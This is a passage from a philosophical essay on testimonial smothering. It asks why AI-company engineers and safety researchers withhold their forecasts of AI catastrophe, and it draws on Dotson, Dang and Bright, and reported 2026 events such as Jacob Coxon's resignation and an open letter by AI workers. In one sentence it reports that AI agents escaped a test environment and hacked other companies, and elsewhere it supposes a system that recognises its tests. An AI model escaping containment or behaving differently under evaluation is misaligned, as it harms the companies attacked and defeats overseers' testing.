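Some respectable claims don't have good support. In *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, Dang and Bright (2021) imagine a scientist, Zahra, who uses the best methods in her field to develop a new hypothesis. She knows that existing research is mostly against it, and she doesn't fully believe it herself. She publishes a paper advocating it anyway, and later work proves her wrong. Dang and Bright say she did what a scientist should do.

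Their real example is the physicist William Henry Bragg. From 1907 he argued in print that X-rays consist of particles, each a positive and a negative charge bound together. He knew that the evidence as a whole was against him, and in 1910 he told a colleague privately that he didn't want to be "dogmatic about it". The theory was false, but his dispute with Charles Barkla, who thought X-rays were waves, led to much useful research. Their published results conflicted because the two men had been producing X-rays of different energies, and this conflict led physicists to discover that the difference mattered.

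Dang and Bright think that science needs people to make such claims. Researchers make more progress if they divide up the possible approaches, and some of those approaches will produce false conclusions. The history of science also gives researchers good reason to suspect that their latest result is wrong. If they could publish only what they believed, they would have to either stay silent or forget that history. Dang and Bright propose instead that a scientist may publish a conclusion if she would be justified in believing it when her only evidence was her own properly conducted study and the earlier work her field expects her to have read.

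This would allow Ana to publish a careful experiment and conclude that current tests can't detect dangerous systems, even if she privately suspects that a better experiment would show otherwise. Ben could do the same with a study concluding that the failures disappear outside the laboratory.

It wouldn't allow either of them to say so on television. Dang and Bright exclude statements to politicians and the public, which they say must meet a different standard. That seems right, because other scientists know that a new conclusion is partly an invitation to test it, whereas a minister may spend money on it next week. In an article for general readers in Nautilus, Dang and Bright note that people tend to regard published science highly and expect it to be true and justified. Public warnings and reassurances both have to meet the expectations of the people who hear them. Starting a useful argument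 wouldn't justify Ana in telling the public that "disaster is coming" or Ben in telling them that "it's perfectly safe".

A work meeting falls between a journal article and a television appearance. Ana's colleagues can test what she says, but they also decide when to release the product. She can avoid most of the difficulty by telling them whether she is giving her considered view or proposing something for them to investigate.

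### Withheld questions and arguments

If Zahra dropped her hypothesis because nobody could follow it, it isn't clear that she would be withholding testimony, since she wasn't going to tell anyone that it was true. People who keep a question to themselves aren't withholding testimony. But both have held back from an inquiry they could have helped.

Hookway's point about questions draws on a case in which a prejudiced teacher ignores a student's contribution to a discussion or treats it as a request for information. The student eventually stops thinking of herself as a participant. Goetze calls injustices like this *zetetic*, from a Greek word for seeking, because they exclude people from inquiry. A student suffers an *anticipatory zetetic injustice* if she keeps such questions to herself because her marginalised position leads her to expect this treatment.

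The same thing could happen to Ana. She asks, "What would we see in the logs if the system were hiding something?" and Colin explains what a log is. Ben asks, "How would we find out that we were worrying too much?" and Mara sends him an introductory reading list. Both have been misunderstood, and the helpful answers make the mistake harder to notice. After enough of these replies, Ana and Ben might stop asking. Goetze's definition wouldn't cover them unless they were marginalised, but the hearer's failure is very similar to the one in Dotson's second condition.

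A refusal to take up a question can also come from someone who understands it. Whitcomb's main example comes from Aristophanes' *Lysistrata*, in which Athenian wives ask their husbands for news of the war. The husbands tell them to shut up because war is men's business, and for a time the wives do. Whitcomb calls this interrogative injustice, and suggests that one way to commit it is to block a question, which means keeping its answer from becoming something both people are trying to find. Saying "I don't know" doesn't block a question. The husbands blocked their wives' questions but understood them, so the wives' silence isn't the kind Dotson describes.

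Hookway's student supports the inclusive view, because a question can't be true or false. A defender of the knowledge view could reply that people ask questions to gain knowledge and testify to give it. But forecasters usually want to do both. When Ana says "10%", she is telling her colleagues something and inviting them to find any mistakes in it.

Henning, in *Leap on this, so I can bust your lip*, builds on Dotson to define *argumentative smothering*, in which an oppressive environment leads someone to heavily modify how she argues so that others will find her argument acceptable. Henning writes about people of colour in universities who have to respond to passive-aggressive "white talk" in language that academics approve of. Such a speaker may convey her whole conclusion but still have to give up her own way of arguing for it.

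Ana might present her forecast only as a cost-benefit calculation, and Ben might begin every remark with five minutes on how worried he is. Neither would be smothering an argument just by doing this. People adapt to their audience all the time, and an engineer who uses a spreadsheet because her manager likes spreadsheets hasn't suffered anything. Henning's definition requires an oppressive environment, which would be hard to find in most well-paid offices, though a researcher on a work visa might face one.

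Stevens (2022), in *Silence at the Meta-Level*, points out that people who disagree about how to argue could in principle stop and discuss the rules. But they tend to need that discussion most when one of them has more power, and then the weaker one may not dare to start it. When people argue about forecasts, they often disagree about who has to prove what. Colin may assume that Ana has to show that the system is dangerous, while Ana thinks the company has to show that it is safe. Mara may assume that Ben has to prove safety beyond doubt, while Ben thinks some evidence of danger should come first. A junior employee can lose such an argument because of an assumption about the burden of proof that nobody mentioned.

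### Judging outside one's field

A better reason for Colin to brush Ana aside might be that she is an engineer talking about the fate of humanity. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it *epistemic trespassing* when experts pass judgement on questions outside their field. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later made confident claims about treating disease with huge doses of vitamin C. Skill in one subject can make people feel competent in another where they lack both the evidence and the training to assess it.

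The charge of epistemic trespassing competes directly with a complaint of testimonial injustice. In *Guilty as charged? Testimonial injustice or epistemic trespassers?* (2024; abstract on PESA Agora), Gerry Dunne asks what is lost when people sideline or dismiss the research-informed testimony of philosophers of education. A speaker may feel that her audience is ignoring her out of prejudice when it has noticed that she lacks expertise in the subject.

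It is hard to say who isn't trespassing when they forecast AI catastrophe, because a forecast for the century involves computer science, economics, politics, military strategy and perhaps biology. Ana knows how her systems behave but may know very little about how governments respond to emergencies. Ben may know about governments but have never trained a model. The people who dismiss their forecasts have the same problem, since Colin's experience with payroll software qualifies him no better to say 0% than to say 10%.

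So the charge shouldn't silence everyone, but it does affect which form of forecast a person can defend. It counts heavily against a flat prediction, fairly heavily against an overall credence, and much less against a conditional claim within the speaker's own subject. Ana can say, "If the system can recognise our tests, then our results overstate how safe it is", and no economist is better placed to judge that. Ben can say, "If the law requires outside inspections, companies will find most of these faults before release", provided he has studied inspections.

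Trespassing also gives Colin a reason to doubt what Ana says, but it doesn't excuse him for misunderstanding her. He can't tell whether she has left her own field until he knows what she is claiming. If her claim is that there is a 50% chance companies will build a sufficiently powerful system, she may be the right person to ask. If it is that there is a 40% chance people will fail to stop it, he could suggest that she talk to someone who has worked in disaster response.

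## Withheld forecasts of AI catastrophe and AI safety, judged case by case

Ana and Ben might have kept quiet for several reasons, and whether their silence counts as testimonial smothering depends on which reasons are real. Suppose Ana has told three colleagues, including Colin, that she thinks an AI catastrophe has a 10% probability. All three heard a prediction of doom, and when she explained that she expects things to turn out fine, they said she was backing down. They think everyone who mentions catastrophe believes in the killer robots from films. Her manager, who thinks the same, decided she was disloyal and gave her next project to somebody else. Ana now tells people only that testing needs work.

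At the safety organisation, Ben has told Mara and two others that he puts the probability of AI catastrophe below 0.1%. They took him to mean that nobody should work on safety. When he added that a small risk still deserves precautions, they said he was finally admitting the danger. They think anyone who gives a low probability believes that technology never does harm. Mara has stopped inviting him to planning meetings, and he now says only that the future is uncertain.

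Both of them are smothering their testimony. Their colleagues easily misunderstand the forecasts, and Ana has lost a project and Ben his place in the meetings because of the resulting false beliefs. The colleagues have misunderstood twice without noticing because they have a mistaken picture of a whole group of speakers, which would make them misunderstand the next such speaker too. Ana and Ben also hold back for the reason Dotson's definition requires, since either would give the number to someone who could understand it.

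Whether Ana and Ben are entitled to their numbers is a separate question from whether Mara understood them. Ana can cite a failed safety test, a decent record on other forecasts and a step-by-step argument, which is probably enough for "I'd put it at roughly 10%". Ben can cite a passed test, a similar record and a similar argument. These support "well below 1%" better than "below 0.1%", because small errors in the steps make a big difference to a very low number. Ben may therefore have to make his forecast less precise. Someone who said 99.9% would have the same problem.

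### Changing one fact at a time

Each row below changes one fact and leaves the rest of the story alone as far as possible.

| What changes | Ana | Ben | Still smothering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hearers understand but disagree | Colin says she gives one failed test too much weight | Mara says he ignores how fast AI is improving | No |
| An explanation works | Colin says, "So it's like a fire risk" | Mara says, "So you'd still keep the tests" | No |
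| Only punishment deters the speaker | Her manager understands her and would deny her a promotion | His director understands him and would cut his job | No |
| A contract is the reason for silence | She has promised not to discuss risk estimates | He has made the same promise | No |
| The speaker is being tactful | Colin has just come back from a funeral | Mara has just come back from a funeral | No |
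| The speaker defers to someone better informed | She adopts the 1% estimate of the colleague who designed the tests | He adopts the 2% estimate of the colleague who ran them | No |
| The forecast is a guess | She got 10% from a podcast | He got 0.1% from a podcast | Yes, but without entitlement to the number |
| The forecast looks bad in hindsight | No catastrophe happens | A catastrophe happens | Yes |

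A speaker who merely *fears* disagreement isn't smothering her testimony either, though Colin might still wrong Ana if content prejudice lies behind his objections.

Dotson's three conditions hold even if Ana's forecast is a guess, because Colin misreads "10%" in the same way wherever she got it. But on the entitlement view he hasn't wronged her over the number, just as the manager didn't wrong Rosa over her dream. Ana would have a better complaint if he couldn't understand even a question about the tests.

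Contracts are harder to judge because they often restrict only what people say to outsiders. Ana could be under contract not to talk to journalists while she smothers her testimony among her colleagues. If the contract also covers her colleagues, we can ask whether she would tell them her probability estimate once it ended. If she would, the contract was keeping her quiet. If she still wouldn't, because they would hear it as a prediction of doom, releasing her from the contract won't get her to share it.

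Deference can look the same as smothering from outside, since in both cases a junior person stops mentioning her own estimate. But someone who defers thinks her hearer knows more than she does, so one way to check is to ask whether her private estimate has changed. If Ana still believes 10% but tells everyone that she leaves such things to the experts, she may have given up rather than deferred.

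### Worries inside the AI companies

Real cases rarely come with this much detail. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and posted that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". According to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and added that it was "just public-facing now".

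So these employees had apparently withheld their fears from the public but not from one another. Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that lobbies for AI regulation, says people were "very scared they would be perceived as too alarmist, too extreme". Leahy is a campaigner describing other people's motives, and the reason he gives is ambiguous. They may have feared that the public would disagree with their estimates as too high, or that it would misunderstand them and hear a 10% risk as certain doom.

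The hearers at Anthropic seem to have been competent. Coxon wrote in a thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, that people there understand the risks well but feel they must build the technology because they don't trust anyone else to act responsibly. paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Carrying on despite the risks isn't a failure to understand them, whether or not it is a sensible decision. Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI hadn't deeply taken in the risks, which is closer to what Dotson means by incompetence, but someone who hasn't taken a risk to heart can still understand a colleague who mentions it.

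Money doesn't explain Coxon's conduct very well. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Staying quiet just to keep shares wouldn't have been testimonial smothering anyway.

Coxon describes, at second hand, the case that comes closest to smothering. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he says that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", although he hears the same people express fear. Mohamed would call this altering, since they still tell newspaper readers about the risk but understate how much it worries them.

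There is some evidence that their audience misreads stronger warnings. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that people have often dismissed such predictions as attempts to market AI products or to get regulation that suits the biggest companies. Someone who mistakes a sincere warning for a sales pitch misunderstands what the speaker is doing, like the man who thought the builder was teasing him about the ladder. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, was evidently trying to correct this mistake when he wrote that he and his colleagues were scared and that this wasn't "galaxy brained marketing".

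But suspicion of marketing isn't always ignorance, because these people do work for companies that sell AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, one of the current and former employees interviewed by the non-profit Palisade Research, encouraged viewers to be suspicious because an AI lab pays her. A reader who asks about commercial motives is taking her advice, but one who would call *any* warning marketing, even from someone who had given up all her shares, is more like Colin.

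Coxon's phrase "to sound sensible" also leaves the executives' motives unclear. An executive who softens his words to reassure investors isn't smothering his testimony, and one who softens them because he thinks the public would panic is being paternalistic. Coxon's account offers some evidence of unsafe content and of an audience that misunderstands, but very little of pernicious ignorance, and none of the executives has confirmed it.

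Zeteo's writers thought the researchers who agreed with Coxon sounded as if they "had been holding it in". Some may have had no forecast to withhold. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know what his probability of literal extinction was. Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research there, may have been reporting everything he thought. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) quotes his post, made hours before Coxon's, which said that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast and was "honestly not sure".

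A smaller case is a first-hand account in the comments on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, a post on an effective altruism forum. A researcher recalls feeling "a little uneasy" about a survey of AI safety and strategy researchers in August 2020. The researcher worried that giving honest probabilities, including one of 65%, would make the researcher or the community "seem a bit weird". The researcher gave them anyway, so no testimony was smothered, and thinks the survey was anonymous. Fear of looking weird also doesn't show that anyone would have misunderstood.

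After two other conversations, the same person noticed that they had given lower probabilities than usual of very powerful AI within ten years. Smothering is deliberate and this wasn't, so it doesn't count either, but it suggests that some people shade their forecasts without knowing it and couldn't report it if asked.

Contracts explain other silences. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) says that Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after refusing to sign a non-disparagement contract, and that he apparently gave up a large shareholding by refusing. The contract would have permanently limited what he could say about his time there. If he had signed and kept quiet because of the contract, his silence would have been contractual. A company that asks for such a promise presumably expects people to understand the criticism.

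In News Anyway's other, vaguer story, a recruiter told an unnamed former safety researcher that several companies had "concerns" about her, based on conversations they couldn't reveal. If this happened as described, it is hard to classify, because the companies may have understood her and decided not to hire her, or someone may have repeated a garbled version of what she said. If there was a misunderstanding, she can't correct it, because nobody will tell her what it is.

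### Doubts inside safety organisations

Safety organisations and their funders can also make dissent risky. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp said that some colleagues had tried to prevent the publication of *Democratising Risk*, their critique of how researchers study threats to humanity's survival. They said these colleagues largely feared offending funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has spent a lot of it on AI safety.

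Cremer and Kemp published their paper rather than withholding it. It also didn't argue that AI was safe, so it is only a rough parallel to Ben's case. They described a fear that funders would understand the criticism and stop paying. A researcher who dropped a paper for that reason would be protecting her grant. Her silence would be closer to smothering if she had learned that funders mistook any criticism of the field's methods for a claim that the risks weren't real.

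Sceptics may also be missing from safety organisations because they never joined. In the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, one reader points out that people who think very powerful AI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. People who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and are unlikely to attend a "summit on existential security". If so, high estimates among the attendees don't show that any of them is hiding a low one. AI companies could lack the most pessimistic people for a similar reason, because someone who is sure that AI will kill everybody may refuse to help build it.

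Other sceptics speak openly. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers criticised a survey of forecasts for how it framed its questions and for funding links to effective altruism. Sceptics can therefore complain to a magazine, but this doesn't show what Ben could say to a donor who pays his salary.

These examples give more detail about worried people than about sceptical ones, but that doesn't show that the worried are silenced more often. Coxon's posts drew more than 100 million views. A researcher who quietly leaves a safety organisation because he thinks AI will probably be fine is unlikely to appear on television, so his reasons are much easier to miss.

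### The July 2026 letter

Many AI workers had spoken openly before Coxon did. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow down AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

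Many people could therefore speak openly about AI risk by then. But many of them weren't defying their employers by signing. Amodei signed too, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI that supports the letter's aim. The timing also helped, because a week earlier OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who later said that the industry might have to pace AI development. An engineer who kept quiet in 2024, before these events, had a different audience.

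The letter's request is also conditional, so Ana and Ben could both sign it. Ben thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, but he could still want a way to slow down in case he is wrong. Their colleagues could not tell from a signature whether the signer put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or 0.1%. The signatures also would not show whether anyone had understood the letter. A senator could read it as a demand to stop all AI research tomorrow, and the signatories might never find out.

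Some of the people who didn't sign may have disagreed, some may have been on holiday, and some may have been afraid. We can't work out from the number of signatures how many were in each group.

### What surveys can detect

A survey could in principle provide more evidence about them. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports one by Movchan Agency, in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When the agency asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity.

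These figures are some evidence that self-censorship is common, but they are weak evidence about smothered forecasts. The question covered safety, capability and accuracy, so an engineer who didn't mention that a chatbot gets dates wrong would count alongside Ana. It also mixed opposite kinds of doubt. Nearly one in four workers said their company overstated what its AI could do, and a worker who kept that view to herself might think the technology too weak to be dangerous.

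The survey question covered only silence kept because speaking felt *professionally risky*, so it would miss a speaker who gave up only because nobody could follow her. Fear of blacklisting doesn't show whether a worker expects to be misunderstood, because a company can blacklist someone whether or not it understood her. The figures therefore don't separate workers who fear being misunderstood from workers who fear being understood, and no survey of AI researchers seems to have done so yet.

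The results of the same survey also depend on who chose to answer. In it, 72% of respondents said they would support a memorandum to pause AI capability. Either this view is now very common in the industry, or people who hold it were more willing to take part.

*Positive Ratings, Hidden Concerns* (Levin, 2026) uses a better design, though on a different group. Employees of a global management consulting firm filled in a survey and then discussed the same themes with an AI interviewer in the same session. In roughly 9 to 18 of 44 first sessions (20% to 41%), depending on what counts as a favourable rating, an employee rated something favourably in the survey and then raised a substantial concern about it in the interview. Even in the interviews, employees softened their concerns and limited how far they went.

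This design can detect when people alter what they say, which simply asking whether they stayed silent would probably miss. A company could collect forecasts privately and compare them with what the same people say in meetings. But a mismatch doesn't prove that anyone held back, since a person can be happy with her manager overall and still have a complaint about him. Researchers would also need to ask, "If everyone in the meeting had understood exactly what you meant, would you have said it?" Ana and Ben would answer yes, while someone who feared only for her equity would answer no.

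*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post, looks for a similar mismatch in public by contrasting survey answers with the way AI researchers talk. If half of them really think their work has at least a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the post argues, they don't sound nearly worried enough on social media. A commenter doubts that the survey supports this inference, and suspects that the post treats the answers as people's final views. A researcher might give 10% as her own impression and then lower it out of respect for colleagues who disagree, in which case her calm tone would be sincere.

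She may also be more concerned about other things. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question. Existential risk wasn't among their top ten concerns, and only 3% said it worried them most. These results don't show what probability the others would give, since people can think a disaster possible and worry more about something nearer. But much of the quiet about extinction could simply be because many researchers would rather talk about something else.

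### When scientists agree

Climate campaigners have much stronger scientific support than Ana or Ben. Vitale and Miller (2020), in *Combatting Epistemic Violence against Young Activists*, apply Dotson's ideas to young people, including climate campaigners. About fifteen members of the Sunrise Movement, aged 10 to 18, went to the office of US senator Dianne Feinstein and asked her to support the Green New Deal, a package of measures on climate change and economic inequality. She replied that it wasn't feasible and that she had co-written an alternative. When they asked her to listen to their reasons, she asked how old they were and told them, "you didn't vote for me".

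Vitale and Miller call this quieting, which makes sense because the children did speak. Their examples of smothering are hypothetical and come from schools. In one, a Native American girl has heard from her parents about Christopher Columbus's part in genocide and slavery, but her textbook praises his "heroic discovery". She keeps quiet, perhaps because she is embarrassed, knows the teacher won't believe her, or wants good grades. Vitale and Miller admit that real examples are harder to identify, since smothering means *not* sharing something.

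They also define smothering as holding back to avoid prejudice or ridicule, which leaves out the hearer's incompetence. If the girl only wants good grades, her teacher may be able to understand her. So the climate literature, like the AI cases, doesn't establish that the hearer is incompetent, and scientific agreement doesn't establish it either.

The agreement does change how much a speaker can take for granted. A ten-year-old who has never seen a climate model is entitled to say flatly that humans are warming the planet, because she can rely on the scientists who have shown it. Poletti (2021), in *Youth Life Writing, Networked Media, Climate Change*, argues that the campaigner Greta Thunberg uses her personal testimony to amplify the testimony of experts. If an adult tells the ten-year-old that global warming is a hoax, the adult is ignorant of a fact, and the child can say so without first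 establishing that fact herself.

Ana can cite experts who share her worry, and Ben can cite experts who don't, but citing them doesn't make either forecast an established fact. Ana and Ben have to explain their own grounds, and rejecting a forecast doesn't show that a hearer is ignorant. So Ana and Ben need to know more about their hearers than the ten-year-old does before they can call anyone perniciously ignorant.

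Personal experience can sometimes support testimony in place of scientific agreement. In *Beyond Vulnerability*, Bell (2023) says that climate policy usually casts disabled people as victims and overlooks what they know, and that repeated disregard can lead to smothering. A wheelchair user who has found that the evacuation bus has no ramp can report this without scientific backing. Ana and Ben can speak from experience about the systems they work with now, but not about a catastrophe or a safe century that hasn't happened.

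Scientific agreement also settles less of the Feinstein case than Vitale and Miller suggest. By their own account, the senator said she understood the dangers of the climate crisis. She disputed that a particular package was feasible, which can't be determined from climate science. Her remark about votes was a poor reason not to listen, but rejecting the Green New Deal didn't make her ignorant about the climate. Ana would make a similar mistake if she called everyone who opposed a pause in AI development ignorant of the risk, and so would Ben if he said the same of everyone who wanted one.
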